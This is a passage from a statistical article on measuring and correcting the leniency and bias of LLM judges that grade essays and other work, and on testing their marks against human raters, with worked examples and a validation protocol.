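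estimate = human approval rate in the sample + weight × (critic's approval rate in the batch − critic's approval rate in the sample)

The next table gives 95% margins of error in percentage points, calculated with the variance formulas from both papers. It assumes a very large batch in which half the items are bad and humans label 200 items chosen at random. The second critic has GPT-4 Turbo's rates on trivia answers.

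| Method | Critic with rates of 96% and 25% | Critic with rates of 96% and 91% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 | ±6.9 |
| Error-rate formula | ±22 | ±3.9 |
| Subtracting the average gap | ±7.2 | ±3.5 |
| Weighted version | ±6.6 | ±3.4 |

With the lenient critic, the error-rate formula is far worse than using the 200 labels alone, and even the best method barely improves on them. Using the more accurate critic halves the margin. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, subtracting the gap always gives a smaller variance than the error-rate formula.

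Lee and colleagues show that the error-rate formula has an advantage when the labels come from a different batch than the one being scored. In the half-bad batch, the lenient critic's approval rate is 35.5 points too high. If the next batch is 90% good, the critic approves 93.9% of it, and subtracting 35.5 points gives an estimate of 58.4%. The error-rate formula gives the correct 90%, as long as the critic's two error rates have not changed.

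### Error rates that depend on the work

The assumption of stable error rates is often doubtful. A code reviewer probably rejects obvious bugs more often than defects that have already passed one set of tests, so error rates measured on code with obvious bugs could badly misstate how much of the code that passed those tests is sound.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how wrong the result can be. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but Mistral Large was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. TPR + TNR − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell right from wrong answers, was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

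| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error-rate formula, same rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error-rate formula, separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted version of prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made the estimate much worse than no correction, and its interval did not reflect the error. Using separate rates avoided this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. The weighted method, with labels for each model, correctly identified the better model but overstated its lead.

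Checking whether the judge's error rates differ between models helps, but a shared correction can still mislead when the check finds no significant difference. On maths questions, the two models were almost tied and Mistral's error rates did not differ significantly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's two rates for each model, the difference between models in TPR + TNR − 1, and the uncertainty of that difference, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor. A funder could do the same for each research field before applying one correction to all its proposals.

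### Combining several judges

Jain and colleagues tried two remedies for the leniency of their fourteen judges of programming feedback. They wanted to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid, and they could check the estimates against experts' labels for six of the models.

The first remedy was a veto, which counted a comment as invalid if at least four of the fourteen judges rejected it. Its largest error for any of the six models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote. Both figures come from data in which the researchers had repaired many missing verdicts. Before the repairs, the majority vote was off by up to 14.8 points, but the missing verdicts had little effect on the veto. The researchers chose the threshold of four using the same human labels, so 2.8 points may somewhat understate the veto's error.

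The veto still had a true negative rate of only 30.9%, with a true positive rate of 95.5%. Given the experts' counts, those rates mean it accepted about 313 invalid comments and rejected about 248 valid ones. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the overall share looked accurate. In a batch that was half invalid, the same veto would accept 82% of the comments. The right number of vetoes therefore depends on the base rate.

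Vetoes and votes also can't catch faults that all the judges miss. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that repeated votes from one model mostly repeat its mistakes. On a set of difficult comparisons, five votes from the small model Qwen3 1.7B were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote. Mixing models from different developers also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent.

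Jain and colleagues' second remedy was a regression. They used the equation above to express the expected approval rate for every pair of judge and comment-writing model. With fourteen judges and fourteen writers, there were 196 observed approval rates and 42 unknowns, which were each writer's share of valid comments and each judge's two error rates. They searched for the values that best fitted the approval rates, with penalties for departing from the human labels where these existed.

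Without human labels, the regression was wrong by up to 15.8 points, because approval rates alone could not distinguish a good writer from a lenient judge. Labels for one writer's comments made it about as accurate as the veto. With labels for five writers, the error on the sixth fell to 1.2 points. That is an average over six trials, each with one writer held out, whereas the veto's 2.8 points is its largest error among six writers, so the regression's advantage may be smaller than it looks. Guessing that the sixth writer matches the average of the other five would be wrong by about 2.3 points on average. The regression roughly halves that error, but labelling five writers' comments took an estimated 200 hours.

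The regression also assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every writer. Jain and colleagues call this "a strong assumption", and it does not hold for Fiedler's biology questions.

### Separate corrections for different kinds of work

If a critic's leniency differs between kinds of work, a single correction will leave some scores too high and others too low. In Rangel and Davalos's study, for example, the typical model scored short essays too high and long ones too low. A separate offset for each length group would remove both errors, but it would also build the human raters' preference for length into the corrected scores, even if those raters reward length for its own sake.

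*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) describes a method, CallM, that finds such groups automatically. It takes a judge's stated confidence that one answer is better than another, along with a numerical summary of the two texts. It then uses human preferences to search for groups of cases in which the confidence is consistently too high or too low, and adjusts the confidence in each group. The aim, called multicalibration, is that when the adjusted confidence is 70%, people agree with the judge about 70% of the time, within every group as well as overall.

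On five collections of paired answers, the method reduced errors linked to the order of the answers by a median of 64%, those linked to length by 60% and those linked to which model wrote the answers by 46%. Specifying which groups to check reduced the errors further. The judge's accuracy also rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average, which an offset couldn't achieve because it can't change the order of any two works.

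The paper tested only choices between two answers, so its results may not carry over to grades. The method also offers weaker guarantees for rare groups, and its largest gains came on collections with tens of thousands of human preferences, more than most universities or funders have. With 100 anchor essays, a single offset would have a standard error of about 16 points on the Brazilian scale. Splitting the essays into five groups of 20 would raise the error to about 36 points for each group's offset, so it makes sense only when the groups differ by much more than that.

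### When a correction expires

A correction applies to one version of a model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays, and the average mark changed significantly in every pair.

| Old model | New model | Change in average mark (out of 1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
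| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The direction of the next change is hard to predict, since Sonnet became more generous in one update and much harsher in the next. Sonnet 4.5 marked 56 points too low, so a school might have added 56 points to every mark. Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points too low, so the same correction would have left its marks 133 points short. The class would seem worse by about three quarters of a standard deviation, although the essays were the same.

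Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one commercial platform, so changes in the software that runs them may have contributed, though the cause makes little difference to a user. Some model names on such platforms point to whichever version the provider currently offers, so marks can change even when the user changes nothing.

To detect such changes, Sunkavalli proposes keeping a fixed set of essays and having both the old and new versions of the model grade them. The user averages the differences in score and tests whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain. With 20 essays, this check detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. When nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm 4% to 6% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions took about 100 essays.

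The smallest shift the check can detect depends on the sample size. If the differences between versions have a standard deviation of 66 points, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of 66 / √20, or about 15 points. The average then has to move by about 31 points to count as significant, so a measured shift of 133 points would easily qualify but one of 19 would not. The check also compares only averages, so it would miss a new version that raises the marks of weak essays and lowers those of strong ones by the same amount. For that reason, it is worth comparing the spread of the marks too.

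Unlike this check, a new correction needs human marks. If the type of essay and the rubric are the same as before, the school can have the new version mark the old anchor sample and recalculate the offset from the existing human marks. In Sunkavalli's simulation, doing this with 100 essays removed the false 133-point decline almost exactly on average, and the result of a single recalculation was usually within 13 points. If either has changed, people have to mark a new sample.

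## Testing agreement with human score distributions

A university that corrects a critic's marks still has to check the corrected marks against human marks, on essays not used in the correction. It needs several statistics because a critic can do well on any one of them and still grade badly.

### What each statistic detects

Suppose that people and a critic grade the same large pool of essays from 1 to 5.

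| Grade | Human share | Critic's share | Human share at or below | Critic's share at or below | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 20% | 5% | 30% | 5% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 40% | 35% | 70% | 40% | 0.30 |
| 4 | 20% | 45% | 90% | 85% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 10% | 15% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The human mean is 3.0 and the critic's is 3.7, so the critic is 0.7 points lenient. The gaps in the last column add up to 0.70. This sum is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) uses to compare models' survey answers with people's:

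distance = sum over all grades of |human share at or below the grade − critic's share at or below it|

The distance is the smallest average amount, in points per essay, that the critic's grades would have to move to match the human distribution. Here, the share of essays at or below each grade is never larger for the critic than for the humans. The critic's grades therefore only have to move down, so the distance equals the difference in means and is entirely due to leniency.

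A critic can also be far from the human distribution without being lenient. If it gave 10% of the essays a 2, 80% a 3 and 10% a 4, its mean would be 3.0 and its distance 0.60, entirely because its scores are compressed toward the middle. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which compares simulated business decisions with real ones, therefore reports the mismatches in mean and spread as well as the distance.

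Subtracting 0.7 from all the lenient critic's grades would remove the leniency but leave a distance of 0.49 from the human grades. Part of that distance remains because the shifted grades fall between whole numbers, and part because the critic's grades are less spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.78 compared with 1.10 for the human grades.

Means, spreads and distances ignore which essay got which grade. Correlation and weighted kappa do not. Weighted kappa, the usual measure in research on essay marking, penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it equals

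weighted kappa = 2 × *r* × *s* × *h* / (*s*² + *h*² + *d*²)

where *r* is the correlation, *s* and *h* are the standard deviations of the critic's and the human grades, and *d* is the difference in means. The next table compares four invented critics, three of them with an assumed correlation of 0.6.

| Critic | Difference in means | Ratio of spreads | Distance | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
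| Lenient (as above) | +0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Severe (the mirror image) | −0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Middling (80% get a 3) | 0 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Random, in the human proportions | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weighted kappa falls when the means or the spreads differ, but it doesn't show which differs or in which direction. In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B was lenient by 30 points and Llama 4 Maverick was severe by 40 points, but both had a weighted kappa of 0.38.

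Accept-or-reject verdicts have the same problem. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives an example with 100 verdicts in which the critic wrongly accepts 20 works and wrongly rejects 10. Accuracy is 70%, the correlation is 0.408 and unweighted kappa is 0.400. Swapping the two error counts would make the critic severe instead of lenient but leave all three figures unchanged. The small gap between kappa and the correlation shows that the critic and the people accepted different shares of the work, but not which accepted more.

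Rao and Callison-Burch also prove that five popular statistics, including the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, are equal when verdicts are two-way, so reporting all five gives no more evidence than reporting one. The statistics differ for graded scores, but *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that correlation, kappa and a third agreement measure still showed similar patterns and gave little insight into why models and people disagreed.

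### Why matching the distribution isn't enough

The random critic in the table draws grades in the same proportions as the human graders without reading the essays, so its mean, spread and distribution match theirs. It gives 26% of the essays exactly the human grade and comes within one point on 66%. But its average grade is 3 both for essays that people gave a 1 and for essays that people gave a 5.

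*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a test of judges for an AI dental-hygiene coach, reports distances between judges' scores but warns that these do not show agreement on individual responses. A proper test needs a human score and a critic's score for each work, and the average error both overall and at each level of quality.

A close match in means can also hide a difference at the pass mark. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, includes exam answers that people wrote without AI help. A model judge gave these answers an average of 50.0 out of 100 and human graders gave them 50.7, but the judge passed 52.3% and the human graders passed 63.3%. With only about 60 answers, chance could explain the gap in pass rates, and the two sets of marks may not cover the same answers. A university that cares about passes would still want to compare pass rates directly.

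The critic also has to be tested on work that nobody used to set it up. If a university tries 27 equally good prompts and keeps the one with the smallest error, luck alone can make that prompt look up to about two standard errors better than it is. Corsi and colleagues avoided this by testing on assignments that they had not used to choose prompts. Public essays and their grades may also have been in a model's training data. Sunkavalli gave models the first 150 words of essays and checked whether they reproduced the rest. No model did so suspiciously often, but Sunkavalli calls this a weak test.

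### Regression to the mean

Sorting essays by the same human grade that serves as the reference distorts the measured error at each level of quality. Suppose that raters A and B grade every essay independently, with the same mean of 3 and the same spread, and that their grades correlate at 0.5. The essays that A gave a 1 will get an average grade of 3 + 0.5 × (1 − 3) = 2 from B, according to the pool-mean formula from the section on base rates, with the correlation as the reliability. The table also includes the lenient critic from above, whose grades correlate at 0.6 with both A's and B's.

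| A's grade | B's average | Critic's average | Critic minus A | Critic minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.84 | +1.84 | +0.84 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.27 | +1.27 | +0.77 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.70 | +0.70 | +0.70 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.13 | +0.13 | +0.63 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.56 | −0.44 | +0.56 |

Compared with A, the critic looks extremely generous to weak essays and slightly harsh on the best ones. Compared with B, it is generous to all the essays, and only slightly more generous to the weak ones. B's errors did not affect how the essays were sorted, so they average out within each row.

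Sunkavalli's check with two raters, described earlier, avoids this distortion. It also compared the human raters with each other as a control. In the two sets where compression persisted, this comparison tended in the opposite direction, so chance variation in the human marks cannot explain the compression.

If most essays have only one human grade, a university can have a second rater grade some of them and divide the slope *b* by the correlation between the raters. Dividing the critic's slope against A, 0.43, by a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.86, close to the slope of 1 that a pure shift would produce.

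Selecting work by the critic's own scores causes a similar error. At Agents4Science, for example, human experts saw only papers that the models had scored 4.0 or higher. Papers that the models overrated were more likely to reach that score, so a comparison using only the selected papers would exaggerate the models' leniency. In the table, the lenient critic's scores are 0.70 points too high overall, but 0.91 points too high on the essays it gives a 5.

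### Which human standard

Competent raters may give the same work different grades. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* argues that criteria often allow several valid readings, so more than one rating is reasonable. It argues that tests go wrong when they force each rater to choose a single rating and then merge the answers into one correct label.

Whether a model counts as lenient can depend on which human marks it is compared with. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared 26 models with three examiners for the Thai bar. The models and examiners broadly agreed on 12 of the 15 items. On the other three, one examiner marked lower than the other two, and 22 of the models marked more like the generous pair. On those three items, these models look lenient only when compared with the strict examiner. Two models had a high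 overall correlation with the strict examiner, but it came from the 12 undisputed items.

The gap between two human raters is the natural benchmark for a critic. The average scores of Sunkavalli's two trained raters were within 1% of the scale of each other, while the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale. The comparison was closer on individual essays. The most accurate model's typical error was larger than a second rater's in three of the four sets (at worst, 3.54 points against 1.88) and slightly smaller in the fourth (2.63 against 2.74).

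A critic's agreement with human raters has to be measured the same way as the raters' agreement with one another. Researchers often compare the critic with the average of a whole panel but compare the raters with one another. This favors the critic, because the average is less noisy than any one rater. If individual raters correlate at 0.5, a critic exactly as good as one more rater would correlate at about 0.65 with the average of six, and so would seem better than the humans.

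*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage by comparing each human rater with the median of the others. It reanalysed model judges of code summaries, code readability and commit messages (short notes that explain a change to a program). The human raters disagreed a lot. All six gave the same score in only 8.5% of cases when rating how well a commit message described the change. Overall, the best judge from each original study agreed with people less well than a held-out human did. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges brought no consistent improvement.

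Some of the model judges appeared to outperform people on the most disputed items, largely because of how the researchers had picked those items. Suppose three raters give a summary 1, 3 and 5. The median is 3, and a new rater's score will almost always be closer to it than the scores of 1 and 5 are to the median of the other two raters' scores. When He and colleagues replaced the model with a held-out human, that person showed the same apparent advantage in judging the content of disputed code summaries.

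### Many-facet Rasch models

Human raters have their own leniency too, and in most real pools each of them grades only some of the work. A many-facet Rasch model estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the raters together, as long as enough of their work overlaps:

log(P(grade *k*) / P(grade *k* − 1)) = quality of the work − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for grade *k*

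P(grade *k*) is the probability that this rater gives this work a *k* on this criterion. The thresholds describe how hard it is to move up each step of the scale. All the terms are in logits. A rater who is one logit more lenient has 2.72 times the odds of giving the higher of any two neighbouring grades.

With invented thresholds of −2, −0.7, 0.7 and 2, a neutral rater gives a middling essay 3.0 on average, and a rater one logit more lenient gives it 3.7. For an essay three logits better, the same leniency raises the average only from 4.68 to 4.87, because the scores are already near the top of the scale. Raw averages would therefore make the rater look less lenient on good essays, while the Rasch model gives the rater the same leniency in both cases.

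Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted a severity scale to 11,143 people's ratings of social media comments for signs of hate speech, then placed nine recent models on it. A rater with low severity on this scale readily sees hatefulness, and so is not lenient towards the commenter. All nine models had lower severity than the median person. Across a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag comments less readily.

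A single severity figure hid differences between the questions. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, but were mostly more reluctant to describe a comment as dehumanising or as a call for violence or genocide. The models agreed well with one another on the question about violence, but this agreement did not reveal that their thresholds were out of order, so the answer options did not work as even steps up a scale.

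Sunkavalli used a Rasch model to estimate each critic's severity on the Brazilian essays, with the human marks set at zero. Severity ranged from −0.38 logits for Llama 3.3 70B to +2.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Rasch model fitted poorly because it assumes that a critic's five sub-scores for an essay vary independently once quality and severity are known, but the sub-scores moved together. Sunkavalli therefore checked the order of the critics against their raw averages and found that it was the same.

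A Rasch model also shows how much raters' severity differs from task to task. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) compared five raters who scored what science teachers wrote about classroom videos. GPT-4 was the most lenient, a conventional scoring program trained on human marks was the strictest, and three people fell in between. The standard deviation of the raters' severity was 0.50 logits when they judged how teachers analysed students' ideas, and 2.52 logits when they judged how teachers assessed a colleague's response, which takes more interpretation. Both figures are rough because there were only five raters.

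The formula gives each rater one severity for all work. A compressed critic breaks that assumption, so an analyst should look at the errors that remain after fitting. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,600 news summaries, with one Rasch model for eight human raters and another for 17 small open-weight language models. The two estimates of a summary's quality correlated at 0.37. The size of the remaining errors correlated at only 0.15, so the summaries that the language models scored erratically were mostly not the ones on which people disagreed. With only expert raters and the larger language models, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but for the remaining errors it was still only 0.09. A university that used human review only for essays its own markers find difficult would miss many of the critic's worst errors.

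### How many human scores

The number of double-graded works needed to detect leniency depends on its size and on how much the critic's error varies from work to work:

number of works ≈ (1.96 × standard deviation of the differences / leniency)²

With this many essays, the test detects leniency about half the time. Replacing 1.96 with 2.8 raises the chance to 80%. For the lenient critic above, whose differences from a human grade have a standard deviation of about 0.89, an 80% chance would take 13 essays. Detecting leniency of 0.2 points would take about 150, and 0.1 points about 600.

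*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* provides data for checking the formula. With a short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored American school essays 0.39 points too low, and detecting this gap took 20 essays. With the full rubric, the gap shrank to 0.05 points, and detecting it took 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other. The published spreads and kappas imply that the score differences have standard deviations of roughly 0.80 with the short prompt and 0.86 with the full rubric, for which the formula gives 16 and about 1,100 essays.

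The study detected a bias in all but two of 200 combinations of model, trait, prompt and collection. The medians mentioned earlier were low because most of the biases were large. On two of the three collections, detecting the bias took about 176 essays or more for a tenth of the combinations.

A small test that finds no leniency is weak evidence that there is none. With 30 essays, the lenient critic's average error would have a margin of about ±0.32 points, so a result of zero would be compatible with leniency of 0.3. Narrowing the margin to ±0.2 would take about 75 essays, and ±0.1 would take about 300.

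Grading the same essays again with the critic shows only whether the critic is consistent, so it does not replace human scores. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) adds that common reliability statistics depend partly on which works the judge scored, so a high value may reflect a varied sample. Several scores for one essay don't count as several essays, because one misreading can make them all wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore advise computing margins of error by resampling whole works.

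### A test protocol

Published tests already require models to agree with human graders. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first requires a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human consensus, then a kappa within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.801. The second condition is a sensible benchmark, but neither condition directly limits leniency. A fixed correlation of 0.80 would also exclude most human reviewers of grants and conference papers, who agree with each other far less than that.

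The steps below are for a university that marks essays from 1 to 5. The limits in the last step are invented, and the university should write down its own limits before the critic grades anything.

1. Have rater A grade a random batch of 600 essays from the pool that the critic will mark, including the failures. Suppose that 10% turn out weak, 70% middling and 20% strong.
2. Draw 60 essays from each group. A simple random sample of 180 would contain only about 18 weak ones.
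3. Have raters B and C grade the 180 essays independently, without seeing A's grades or the critic's. From here on, A's grades serve only to sort the essays.
4. Choose the prompt and fit any correction on other essays. Then run the critic on the 180 exactly as the university will use it, with the same model version and the same number of essays per chat. Count refusals and missing grades separately.
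5. Subtract the average of B's and C's grades from the critic's grade for each essay, and average the differences within each group. Then weight the groups by their true shares. If the critic is 1.2 points lenient on weak essays, 0.5 lenient on middling ones and 0.1 severe on strong ones, its leniency in the real pool is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.45. The unweighted average would be 0.53.
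6. Work out the margins of error. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin is ±0.23 for each group and ±0.17 for the weighted figure. The random sample would have given about ±0.13 overall but ±0.42 for weak essays.
7. Compare the critic with B, and C with B, on correlation, ratio of spreads, distance, typical error and the share of essays wrongly passed, using the same weights. Then swap B and C and average the results. Even two sets of human grades differ somewhat. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), two halves of the human answers to one survey were typically 0.05 apart, compared with an average of 0.19 between models and people.
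8. Pass the critic only if the whole margin for its weighted leniency lies between −0.3 and +0.3, the whole margin for weak essays lies between −0.5 and +0.5, its typical error is at most a tenth larger than that of a human rater, and it wrongly passes no more essays than a human rater does. The critic in step 5 fails on leniency alone, since its margins run from 0.28 to 0.62 overall and from 0.97 to 1.43 for weak essays.
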